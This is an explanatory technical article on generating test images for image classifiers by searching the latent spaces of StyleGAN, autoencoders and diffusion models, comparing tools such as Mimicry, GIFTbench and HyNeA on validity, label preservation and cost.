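# Generating test images for a classifier by searching StyleGAN's latent space

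## Testing a classifier with generated images, and how StyleGAN draws them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or kinds of animal. One way to test a classifier is to run it on pictures from an image generator, a second neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Changing the numbers changes the image, so a search program can try many vectors to find images that the classifier gets wrong or places between two classes. StyleGAN, a family of generators that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA introduced in 2018, suits this work because its latent vectors give unusually fine control over the image. Most of the research and much of its vocabulary (oracles, boundary tests, test generators) come from software engineering.

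### What a classifier returns, and what a test set misses

For each image, the classifier under test computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale, but a larger logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If a digit classifier returns a logit of 4 for the class "5", 3 for "6" and 0 for each of the other eight, the confidences are about 0.66 for "5", 0.24 for "6" and 0.01 for each of the rest. The classifier therefore labels the image "5".

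A classifier's confidence changes little as it nears 1, even when the logit rises a lot. With two classes, raising one logit from 5 to 8 while the other stays at 0 moves the confidence only from 0.993 to 0.9997. Some tools therefore use the logits directly. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents one such tool, Detect, which measures how a classifier responds to small, controlled changes in an image.

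Between the images that a classifier labels "5" and those it labels "6" runs a decision boundary: the set of images for which the two classes tie for first place. When an altered image crosses it, the top-ranked class changes, which testers call a flip. An exact tie almost never occurs in computer arithmetic, so in practice a boundary image is one with two nearly equal confidences. Its top-ranked class may be right or wrong, as Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, point out. (Their tool, Mimicry, looks for exactly such images.)

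Boundary testing has long been used in software. Weißl and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two integers. A tester tries the smallest and largest allowed values, their immediate neighbours and a value in the middle, so five values for each of the two inputs make 25 tests. Images have no comparable list of boundary values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, can take roughly 10^1888 forms at 256 grey levels per pixel, and nearly all of them look like static.

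Developers therefore usually rely on a held-out test set. They put aside part of their labelled images, train the classifier on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside images it gets right. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The resulting accuracy is a fair estimate for images of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the collection, but it is much less informative about rare ones. Riccio and Tonella (2022) write in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that large, representative and correctly labelled test sets are often too laborious to assemble. The classifier also goes untested on any kind of image the collectors did not include.

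More images from the same source would not fix every problem. Chen and colleagues describe classifiers that learn shortcuts, which are cues such as background, lighting or an accompanying object that happen to occur with the right answer. If nearly every cow in a collection stands on grass, a classifier can do well by recognising grass. The test images share this coincidence with the training images, so accuracy stays high and nobody notices the shortcut.

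### The missing label

Unlike the images in a held-out set, a newly generated image has no label. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and the oracle problem as the challenge of finding one. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say cannot be known except in trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge, which is slow and expensive.

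Most people who generate test images get around this by slightly changing a seed, an image whose class they know, and assuming its label still applies. If the classifier gives the new image a different label, they record a failure.

The assumption can cause two kinds of error. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Suppose the seed shows a 5, and the changes bend the stroke so far that any reader sees a 6. A classifier that answers "6" is right but fails the test because its answer differs from the borrowed label. The oracle is therefore incomplete, and the count of faults is too high. A classifier that still answers "5" is wrong but passes, so the oracle is also unsound and real faults are missed.

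When the seeds come from a generator, the tester asks for a 5 and assumes the picture shows a 5, so the label is only as reliable as the generator. Some tools do without labels altogether. For example, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) presents ORBIT, which replaces the known answer with substitute oracles, including some based on flipping the image or adding noise to it. Such checks can expose an unstable answer but can miss one that is stable and wrong.

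### Three ways to make a test image

The most direct method is to alter pixels. DeepXplore, one of the tools in Riccio and Tonella's comparison, covers part of the picture with a small patch of random pixels or brightens or darkens the whole picture, and DLFuzz adds noise. Both also search for changes that activate as many of the network's internal units as possible, on the theory that inactive units are untested. This approach works on any image and needs no knowledge of what the image shows. But the results stay close to the original images, so adding noise to a handwritten 5 never produces a 5 in another handwriting. Riccio and Tonella add that such alterations are rare in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and they consider these tools more relevant to security testing, where an attacker might plant the alteration, than to functional testing.

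A second family of methods works on a hand-built model of the subject. DeepJanus converts the bitmap of a digit into a vector drawing, a curve with control points, then moves the points and turns the drawing back into pixels. With sensible limits on the movement, the shape can change while the image still consists of pen strokes. The method only works for subjects that have such a model. Weißl and colleagues could run DeepJanus on digits, items of clothing and house numbers, but had to leave it out for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger one, because no such model exists for photographs of subjects such as hens.

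In latent-space methods, a generative network learns a model of the images from examples. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) motivate this approach in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* by noting that images are costly to collect and hard to sample at random, so testers had relied on small local changes to existing ones. Their tool, SINVAD, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and rebuilds images from them. Because SINVAD searches among these vectors, it can end far from any image in the original collection and still produce something that resembles a digit or a shoe.

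The images a latent search can find depend on the generator and its training data. Mimicry, for example, uses a generator trained on the same data as the classifier. This suits a search for untested mixtures and in-between cases, but it is unlikely to reveal that the data lacks, say, animals photographed at night, because the generator was not trained on such pictures either.

The choice among these methods also depends on what the tester wants to know. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, distinguish robustness testing from generalisation testing, in which they include boundary testing. Robustness testing stresses a classifier with changes that preserve the picture's meaning, and pixel methods are mainly used for this. Generalisation testing looks for new but valid inputs that cross or expose decision boundaries.

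In a robustness test, the right answer should stay the same, so a flip is a failure if the change to the image really was harmless. A generalisation test may change what the picture shows, in which case a flip may be correct, so someone has to look at the image before calling it a fault.

Papers differ slightly in what they mean by robustness. For Chen and colleagues, it concerns features that are irrelevant to the task, even when the change is obvious. In their example of a classifier that detects glasses, adding or removing glasses should change the prediction, but changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight should not. Those irrelevant changes still lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes flipped its answer. A latent-space method can therefore test robustness too, if it can change one such feature without disturbing the others.

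### Validity, realism and label preservation

An ordinary program can reject invalid input; for example, a square-root function raises an error when given a negative number. A classifier has no such check, so an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will still return the name of an animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore define an image as valid for a task if a person who knows the subject can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes.

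An image is realistic if it looks as if it could have come from the real source of such images. Their example is a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic, though people may still recognise it as an animal. A dog with purple fur, for instance, would be valid because anyone could name its class, but unrealistic because it would not look like a real photograph. The car, by contrast, is realistic but invalid. The purple dog would also preserve its label, since people would still see the class of the seed, a dog. If the alteration went on to reshape the muzzle and ears until everyone saw a convincing cat, the image might be valid and realistic, but it would no longer preserve the label, and a classifier that answered "cat" would be correct.

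Studies do not always distinguish between these criteria. Merabishvili and colleagues use "valid" to mean plausible and recognisable to people, so their term partly covers realism. Weißl and colleagues asked assessors to select every class they could recognise in an image, or "not applicable". They counted an image as valid if the assessor selected any class, and as label-preserving if the assessor selected the original one. Meeting one criterion is little evidence that an image meets the others.

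People cannot look at everything, so testers also compute measures. Four of them recur in this literature.

- L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the corresponding pixels of two images.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch, with 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS is the distance between two images in the internal features of a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.
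- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, through the statistics of their features in a network called Inception; lower is better.

L2 is the crudest of the three measures. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment*. They altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, adjusting each alteration to give the same average squared pixel error. A uniformly brightened or darkened version scored 0.99 on SSIM and a blurred one 0.71, which is much closer to how a viewer would rank them. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements and found that network features agreed with people far better than L2 or SSIM did. None of the three measures takes classes into account, so a small stroke that turns a 5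 into a 6 may change their scores very little.

FID, introduced by Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, cannot rate a single picture. It can also miss differences between generators. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, show generators with identical FID scores but markedly different visual quality. They suspect the cause is FID's feature network, which responds more to texture than to shape.

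### How StyleGAN turns numbers into a picture

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mix of real and generated ones are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its errors and the generator to increase them, until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. After training, a tester needs only the generator to produce images.

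Heusel and colleagues describe mode collapse, a failure of GAN training in which the generator produces good examples of a few kinds of image but loses the variety of the real data. A search of the latent space cannot find kinds of image that the generator no longer produces, even if its other images are good.

In earlier GANs, the generator takes a random vector as input to its first layer and produces the whole picture from it. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced a generator that first passes the random vector through a mapping network. This vector, z, contains 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and belongs to a space called Z. The mapping network has eight layers and converts z into w, another vector of 512 numbers, in a space called W. In the class-conditional versions that Mimicry and the truncation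 study use, the mapping network also receives the class, so the tester can request an image of a 5 or a truck. Before generating the image, the tester may also move w towards the average w, which is known as truncation.

The vector w then goes to every layer of the synthesis network, which produces the image. A generator for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 18 such layers, two at each resolution from 4 by 4 upwards, and each normally gets an identical copy of w. If the tester lets each layer have its own vector instead, the search takes place in a larger space, W+, with 18 times 512 numbers. A generator of 32-by-32 images, the size of those in CIFAR-10, likewise has two layers per resolution, or eight in total.

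At each layer, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns the layer's copy of w into style values, which act on the layer's channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some visual feature is present at each place in the picture. The style values for all channels in all layers together make up the space S, or StyleSpace.

The synthesis network starts from a small learned grid, 4 by 4 with 512 channels, which is the same for every image. It filters the channels and enlarges the grid layer by layer. In the 2018 design, each layer normalises each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiplies the channel by one style value and adds another. The normalisation removes the previous style's effect on the channel's overall strength. Each style therefore controls one filtering step before the next style replaces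 it, which is why a change at one layer tends to alter only certain aspects of the image.

Finally, each layer adds random noise, separately at every pixel, with a learned strength for each channel. The noise fills in detail that has no fixed pattern. In portraits, it moves individual hairs without changing identity or pose. Karras and colleagues noticed that in cats it also affected the position of the paws. A tester should hold the noise fixed during a search, because otherwise the picture may change even when the vector stays the same.

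Most of the testing work uses the second version, StyleGAN2, which keeps this plan but fixes a flaw in the normalisation step that left blobs like water droplets in most images. Karras and colleagues eliminated the droplets by replacing that step with "demodulation", in which the network multiplies the filter weights by the style values and then divides them by the spread this is expected to cause, without measuring the channels themselves. They also removed the added style value, leaving a single scale per channel.

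### What the layers control, and style mixing

The 2018 paper groups the layers by resolution. For faces, the coarse layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8) control pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. The middle layers (16 by 16 and 32 by 32) control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. The fine layers, at higher resolutions, mostly control the colour scheme and small-scale texture. For bedrooms, the three groups roughly correspond to camera viewpoint, furniture, and colours and materials, respectively.

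These boundaries do not carry over directly to the small images common in classifier testing, because a 32-by-32 generator has no layers above that resolution. Weißl and colleagues describe the first three layers of StyleGAN2 as coarse, the next four as middle and the rest as controlling little besides colour. In an eight-layer generator, that leaves one layer for colour. The order from shape to surface is dependable, but the exact boundaries have to be found for each generator.

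Style mixing makes use of this order. As Karras, Laine and Aila define it, the generator maps two random vectors, z₁ and z₂, to w₁ and w₂, feeds w₁ to the layers before some crossover point and w₂ to the layers after it. With an early crossover, the picture takes its pose and general shape from the first image and nearly everything else from the second. Each layer receives one vector or the other, with no blending. (Testers have since changed this, and some tools that speak of style mixing compute weighted averages.)

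The designers also mixed styles during training so that the network would not rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles. In a generator trained without mixing, combining two vectors at a random point worsened the FID on faces from 4.42 to 8.22. With mixing in 90 percent of training images, the same operation worsened it only from 4.40 to 5.11. This matters for testing because testers learn nothing useful about a classifier from a badly distorted mixed image.

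### Why the choice of latent space matters

A tester could search Z directly, but its vectors follow a fixed normal distribution, and the generator has to match the frequencies of the training images to it. The 2018 paper gives the example of a collection with men and women, long hair and short, but no long-haired men. Since every region of Z must give a plausible image, the mapping from Z to image features has to bend so that the missing combination disappears, and a straight path through Z may then change several features at once. The vectors in W have no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. The designers argue that training pushes it to do so, because realistic images should be easier to generate from separated features.

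To check this, they introduced perceptual path length. The procedure picks two random vectors and a random point on the path between them, then moves one ten-thousandth of the way along the path. It measures the perceptual distance between the images before and after this step, using the same kind of network features as LPIPS. It then divides the distance by the square of the step size and averages over 100,000 samples. A low score means small steps make small, even changes. The results on faces were as follows.

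| Generator | Space | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 |
| Traditional, eight-layer mapping network | W | 324.5 |
| Style-based, without noise | W | 446.2 |
| Style-based, with noise | W | 200.5 |
| Style-based, with noise and style mixing in training | W | 234.0 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest evidence for W because they measure the same generator in both spaces, at 896.2 in Z and 324.5 in W. Even this comparison somewhat overstates W's advantage, since adding the mapping network made Z far more tangled than before. Comparing the traditional design, at 412.0, with the finished StyleGAN, at 234.0, also supports W, but these are two different networks, and much of the gain comes from the noise inputs. Without them, the style-based generator was worse than the traditional one, at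 446.2. This is probably because a generator without noise has to produce every stray hair from the latent vector, so a small step rearranges the hair.

Even in W, a point halfway between two good vectors may lie in a region that the mapping network never produces, and the generator can draw it badly. StyleGAN2 improved this by adding a training penalty that applies when a step of fixed size in W changes the image by much more or less than usual. With this and the other changes, path length fell from 212.1 to 145.0 on faces and from 1,484.5 to 415.5 on cars. These 2019 figures use whole images and only the ends of the paths, so they are not comparable with those in the table. When steps of the same size change the image by similar amounts, a search can use distance in W as a rough guide to how much the image will change.

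S is better than W for changing one feature at a time. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) scored the spaces for disentanglement, the degree to which each number in the vector relates to only one visual attribute. A perfect score is 1; Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. Chen and colleagues accurately cite the scores for W and S as their reason for building Detect on S. In a separate comparison with W+, the advantage was smaller, with 0.63 for S and 0.54 for W+. All these scores come from a face generator, where researchers have ready-made classifiers for attributes such as smiles and glasses, and they may not hold for trucks or handwritten digits.

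S is also large. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues (2021) count 6,048 style channels that control features in a 1024-by-1024 generator, and another 3,040 that affect the conversion to colour. A tester has to search for the channel that controls a given attribute, and sometimes there is none. Of the 26 facial attributes they examined, 16 had at least one channel that controlled the attribute cleanly. They found none for "young", because age goes together with wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses in the photographs, and each of those has its own channels, so a tester who wants an older face has to change several channels at once.

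## Choosing the generator: StyleGAN, autoencoders or diffusion models

A tester needs a generator that can produce images of the classes the classifier under test recognizes. Pretrained StyleGANs exist for some standard datasets. For other data, the tester has to train one, and the number of available images limits the choice of generator. Compared with StyleGAN, variational autoencoders (VAEs) run faster but produce blurrier images. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, produce convincing photographs but take far longer per image.

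### StyleGAN2-ADA or StyleGAN-XL

Training a modern GAN normally takes between 100,000 and a million images. With fewer, the discriminator memorises the real images, its output stops giving the generator useful guidance, and the generated images get worse as training continues. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) introduced adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) to address this. ADA randomly shifts, rotates, recolours or otherwise alters both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. The discriminator rarely receives the same image twice, so the real images are harder to memorise.

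The generator may start to draw rotated or recoloured pictures, depending on how often the alterations occur. If every image got a random quarter-turn, upright and sideways pictures would be equally common, and the generator would settle on an orientation by chance. If the program skips the turn part of the time, upright pictures stay more common among the real images, and the generator can match that only by drawing upright ones. Karras and colleagues found such leaks unlikely while the probability of each alteration stayed below about 0.8. This probability starts at 0, and the program raises it during training whenever the discriminator rates more than about 80 percent of the training images as real, which is a sign of memorising.

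With ADA, a few thousand images are often enough for results that previously took ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, ADA and some tuning of the network also lowered the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42. With 2,000 real images or fewer, however, FID becomes unreliable because its bias starts to outweigh differences between generators. It is therefore a poor basis for choosing a generator for a set of 1,500 medical scans, for example.

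ImageNet has plenty of images, but they span a thousand very different classes, and StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 49.2 on it at 256 by 256 pixels (lower is better). *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) reduced this to 2.30 by changing how the network trains. Training begins with images of 16 by 16 pixels and adds layers as the resolution rises. The discriminators compare real and generated images using features from two pretrained networks rather than raw pixels. At higher resolutions, training also penalises the generator when a pretrained ImageNet classifier fails to recognise the requested class.

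That last step is a concern for testers, because a generator trained to make images that one ImageNet classifier recognises may produce fewer of the odd, hard-to-recognise images on which another would fail. Sauer and colleagues did not examine this. They did worry that using classifiers might make their FID look too good, so they recomputed it with a randomly initialised network, and StyleGAN-XL still came out ahead.

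Testers may also care about recall, which estimates how much of the variety in the real images the generator reproduces. At 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN-XL scored 0.53, compared with 0.28 for BigGAN, an earlier ImageNet generator, and 0.63 for the diffusion model ADM. By this measure, ADM offers the most variety to search. StyleGAN-XL's designers found high-quality edits through W noticeably harder than in StyleGAN2, although methods that work on the style values in S did better. They also report that truncation, which normally raises fidelity but reduces variety, did not raise StyleGAN-XL's fidelity score.

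For Mimicry, Weißl and colleagues trained a separate StyleGAN2 of about 21 million parameters on each of three image datasets. The FID was 0.91 for MNIST, 2.34 for FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and 4.20 for SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). These scores can't be used to rank the generators, because FID depends on the dataset as well as the network. StyleGAN accepts only square images whose sides are a power of two, so they padded the 28-by-28 images in MNIST and FashionMNIST to 32 by 32. They also copied the single grey channel of these images three times. For CIFAR-10 they used a pretrained StyleGAN2, and for ImageNet a pretrained StyleGAN-XL with 158 million parameters.

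### With or without classes

Mimicry mixes each seed with an image of the class that the classifier ranks second, so it needs a class-conditional generator, which can generate images of a chosen class. Conditioning can also improve image quality. On CIFAR-10, the best conditional version of StyleGAN2-ADA scored an FID of 2.42, compared with 2.92 for the best unconditional version.

Conditional GANs can lose their advantage when data is scarce. *Collapse by Conditioning* (2022) reports that they suffered severe mode collapse when trained on small collections, while unconditional GANs produced better images from limited data. Similarly, in short training runs during its development, StyleGAN-XL produced near-identical images within each class, with a recall of 0.004. Recall rose to 0.15 after the designers gave each class a starting code computed from real images of that class. With this kind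 of collapse, a tester who uses a hundred seeds for one class may get only a handful of different images, even if every one looks good.

An unconditional generator avoids the problem but produces images without labels, so the tester needs another way to determine each seed's class. If the classifier under test labels the seeds, its mistakes end up in the labels that the tester later uses to judge it. A second classifier or a person can label them instead, but this takes extra work.

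### Which images to train on

Most testers train the generator on the classifier's training data because the images and labels are already available. The generated images also stay close to the kind the developers built the classifier to handle, so a failure is hard to dismiss as the result of an unfamiliar kind of image.

But the generator then picks up the collection's chance correlations and labelling mistakes as well as its gaps. If nearly every cow stands on grass, the search will rarely produce the cow on a beach that would expose a classifier's reliance on grass. If some of the 7s are labelled "1", a conditional generator may draw 7s when the tester requests a 1. And if the generator has nearly memorised its training images, the search mostly tests the classifier on images it has already learned.

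Training the generator on images that the classifier has not seen would address memorisation. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) makes this more practical, because several thousand held-out images can be enough. Held-out images would not fill the gaps in the classifier's training data, because they usually come from the same source.

The tester can also fine-tune a generator already trained on a larger collection. In the experiments of Karras and colleagues, this generally beat training from scratch. They measured quality with the kernel inception distance (KID), which is similar to FID but is not biased on small samples. Lower scores are better. On 1,336 faces from the Metropolitan Museum's art collection, a generator trained from scratch with ADA scored 2.41 (in thousandths), while one that started from photographs of faces scored 0.81. But on 1,944 images of breast-cancer tissue,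 starting from photographs of faces gave a slightly worse score than training from scratch, 3.36 against 2.88. Also freezing part of the discriminator improved the score to 1.91.

When a generator trained on one collection of images was retrained on another, the variety of the first collection mattered more than its resemblance to the second. A face generator could start equally well from a model trained on celebrity portraits or one trained on dog pictures. A cat generator could start from the dog model, but not from models trained on the less varied collections of faces.

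Fine-tuning makes the generator's output more like the new collection, so it is not a dependable way to fill gaps. A large text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has an advantage here because a tester can describe the missing case in words, but the resulting picture may not look like what the classifier's real camera would record.

### One search, three kinds of generator

Comparisons of testing tools usually change both the generator and the search. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search on VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model. They used five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bear and pizza).

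The GANs were a conditional DCGAN, an early convolutional design, for the small images and BigGAN for ImageNet. Neither is a StyleGAN, and both generate images from a random vector of 100 or 128 numbers, with no intermediate space like W. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for each task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged.

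Because a VAE can encode existing images, the VAE seeds were real test images with known labels. The GAN and diffusion seeds were random vectors, with the class given as a label or in a text prompt. (A GAN can start from a real photograph too, but the tester first has to search for a vector that reproduces it, and the copy may be rough. With StyleGAN-XL, Sauer and colleagues reached an average accuracy on ImageNet photographs that corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 21 percent of the full brightness range. Fine-tuning the generator around each vector made the copies nearly exact.)

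The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds the better ones. It starts from a seed that the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 variants by adding random noise to the latent vector. It then scores each variant by its fitness:

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

Suppose a seed shows a 5 and the classifier's confidences are 0.66 for "5" and 0.24 for "6". Its fitness is the difference, 0.42. If a variant gets 0.45 for "5" and 0.47 for "6", its fitness is −0.02. A negative value means a misclassification, so the search stops and returns the image.

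Otherwise, the ten variants with the lowest fitness survive. To fill the other 15 places, the program picks two survivors, joins the first part of one vector to the remaining part of the other, and adds new noise. It also clips every number to the range observed during the generator's training, which Maryam and colleagues found essential for keeping the images valid. The search stops after at most 250 rounds.

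The program multiplies standard normal noise by a step size, which doubles whenever a round fails to improve the best fitness and returns to its starting value after an improvement. The benchmark compares two starting sizes, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of the latent values. Four rounds in a row without improvement make the step 16 times as large, so a search that starts at the smaller size can soon take steps larger than the other starting size.

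For each task and generator, Maryam and colleagues drew 100 seeds. They recruited 364 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to assess the misclassified images, with two assessors per image. Each assessor named the class they saw or marked the image as not belonging to the task. An image counted as valid only if both assessors gave it a class. For searches that began with large steps, the table shows how many of the 100 seeds the classifier labelled correctly, how many led to a misclassification, how many of the misclassified images were valid, and how many still showed the seed's class.

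| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 99, 73, 36 | 99, 96, 67, 42 | 87, 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 66, 26, 8 | 84, 83, 30, 15 | 95, 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 39, 12, 4 | 69, 69, 22, 5 | 87, 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 14, 9 | 85, 85, 71, 23 | 87, 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 25, 20, 15 | 99, 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 73, 63 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN lost 31 of its 100 seeds before the search began. All 69 remaining searches ended in a misclassification, which looks like a perfect record. But the assessors could agree that an image belonged to the task in only 22 cases, and only 5 images still showed the seed's class. The diffusion model started with 87 usable seeds, and all of them led to misclassifications as well. Of those images, 54 were valid and 37 kept their label. Both generators therefore had a success rate of 100 percent by the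 usual count, although one delivered about seven times as many images that could support a claim of a fault. (The paper's text puts the gap in preserved labels at up to 32 times, but its own table gives 37 and 5.)

On MNIST digits, the order was reversed. With large steps, the GAN produced 42 label-preserving failures, the VAE 36 and the diffusion model 12. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on colour images, had trouble adapting to small greyscale ones. The VAEs did badly on ImageNet because their images were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears and 25 of 100 pizzas, even though those seeds began as real photographs.

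For the diffusion model, the effect of larger steps depended on the dataset. The number of label-preserving failures rose from 29 with small steps to 37 with large ones on CIFAR-10, but fell from 15 to 4 on SVHN.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about diffusion models and GANs in general than its design suggests. Maryam and colleagues trained every generator on the classifier's training data, but Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, while the VAEs and GANs were trained from scratch. They also set Stable Diffusion to follow the prompt fairly closely when generating the seeds and more loosely during the search, so some of the change between a seed and the final image may come from the looser setting rather than the search.

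The results are even weaker evidence about StyleGAN. Karras and colleagues list a published FID of 14.73 for BigGAN on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.42 for StyleGAN2-ADA (lower is better), and DCGAN is older than both. A StyleGAN would probably have kept more than 5 of its 69 images recognisable, but nobody has tested one on this benchmark.

### What the better pictures cost

Diffusion models are slow because each image takes many passes through a large network. Maryam and colleagues measured these average times per image on one graphics card, in milliseconds.

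| Collection | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.7 | 961 |
| SVHN | 4.07 | 1.75 | 1,213 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.51 | 1.73 | 1,903 |
| ImageNet | 11.92 | 20.68 | 1,946 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model took about 1,100 times as long per image as the GAN. It needed fewer rounds per search, on average 14 instead of 26 with large steps, but its searches still took far longer. With 25 images per round, an average GAN search generates about 640 images in roughly one second, while an average diffusion search generates about 350 in 11 minutes. The GAN produced 5 images that kept their label and the diffusion model produced 37, so each such image took about 15 seconds of machine time with the GAN and 26 minutes with the diffusion model.

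Diffusion models are slower, but their images need less human checking. People had to inspect about 14 GAN images for every one that kept its label, but only two or three diffusion images. If the assessors are radiologists, whose time is expensive, the diffusion model may well cost less overall. A GAN is clearly the better choice for a developer who wants thousands of digit images overnight.

The three generators for CIFAR-10 each took between six and eight hours to train. BigGAN took 15 days on ImageNet, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the two ImageNet classes took half an hour. That comparison favours Stable Diffusion, because the half hour excludes its original training, which someone else had already done, and because BigGAN had a thousand classes to learn.

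StyleGAN runs slower than the VAEs but faster than the diffusion model. Weißl and colleagues report that Mimicry with StyleGAN2 took 77 to 81 seconds per 15,000 iterations, or a little over 5 milliseconds per iteration, including the classifier's prediction. With StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet, it took 413 seconds, or about 28 milliseconds per iteration. SINVAD, which uses VAEs, took between 3 and 8 seconds for the same number of iterations. Network size alone does not explain the gap, because SINVAD's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has 83 million parameters and Mimicry's StyleGAN2 has only 20 million.

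Diffusion is also getting faster. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses 3 to 20 denoising steps to generate images that mislead classifiers, where earlier diffusion methods typically needed hundreds, and reports a tenfold speedup. The images were meant for adversarial attacks, so the result does not show that such short runs suit functional testing, but it does suggest that diffusion need not take two seconds per image.

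### Steering a diffusion model with HyNeA

Another reason Chen and colleagues prefer StyleGAN is that the latent representations of diffusion models do not separate visual features well, so a tester has less control over what changes. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with HyNeA, a tool that steers the diffusion model through a second network running beside it instead of changing the latent vector.

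HyNeA builds on ControlNet, a method for guiding diffusion models with extra inputs such as a sketch or a pose. ControlNet copies part of the diffusion model into a side network and keeps the original frozen. The side network acts on the original through connections whose weights start at zero, so at first it changes nothing. Developers then train the side network on many pairs of images and control inputs. Testers have no such pairs because they don't know in advance what the failures look like, so HyNeA trains a new side network for each test image, using the classifier's response.

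HyNeA starts with an ordinary image of the requested class, which the classifier must recognise. In each step, it passes the classifier's prediction to the side network, generates a complete image and gives that image to the classifier. It then computes a loss that combines the L2 distance between the new image and the original with the cross-entropy for the target class, which is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's confidence in that class. In the example above, the confidence in "6" is 0.24, so the cross-entropy for the target "6" is about 1.4. At a confidence of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. A low total loss means that the classifier favours the wrong class although the image has changed little.

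HyNeA then calculates the gradient, which is how much each weight of the side network affects the loss, by working back through the classifier and all the denoising steps. It uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Mimicry and the genetic search have no gradient. They use only the classifier's output, so they have to find good changes by trial and error.

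Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the diffusion version of the search by Maryam and colleagues. For ImageNet they used ten classes and asked people to rate a sample of the results. Fine-tuned GIFTbench models were available for only two of the classes, teddy bear and pizza.

| ImageNet result | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Diffusion | StyleGAN | Diffusion |
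| Uses gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Share of images misclassified | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Average time per test image | 94 s | 109 s | 206 s |
| Average number of images tried | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Label preservation, by human judgement | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Realism, by human judgement | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

HyNeA's advantage in label preservation and realism was statistically significant against both other methods, but the ratings came from only 20 valid responses in two batches, and agreement between the raters was at most fair. HyNeA and Mimicry had similar running times. Each HyNeA step took nearly 4 seconds, about 85 times as long as a Mimicry step, but HyNeA needed only about a hundredth as many steps. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry's search would take around 1,150 seconds per test if it ran on a diffusion model, though they did not build that combination.

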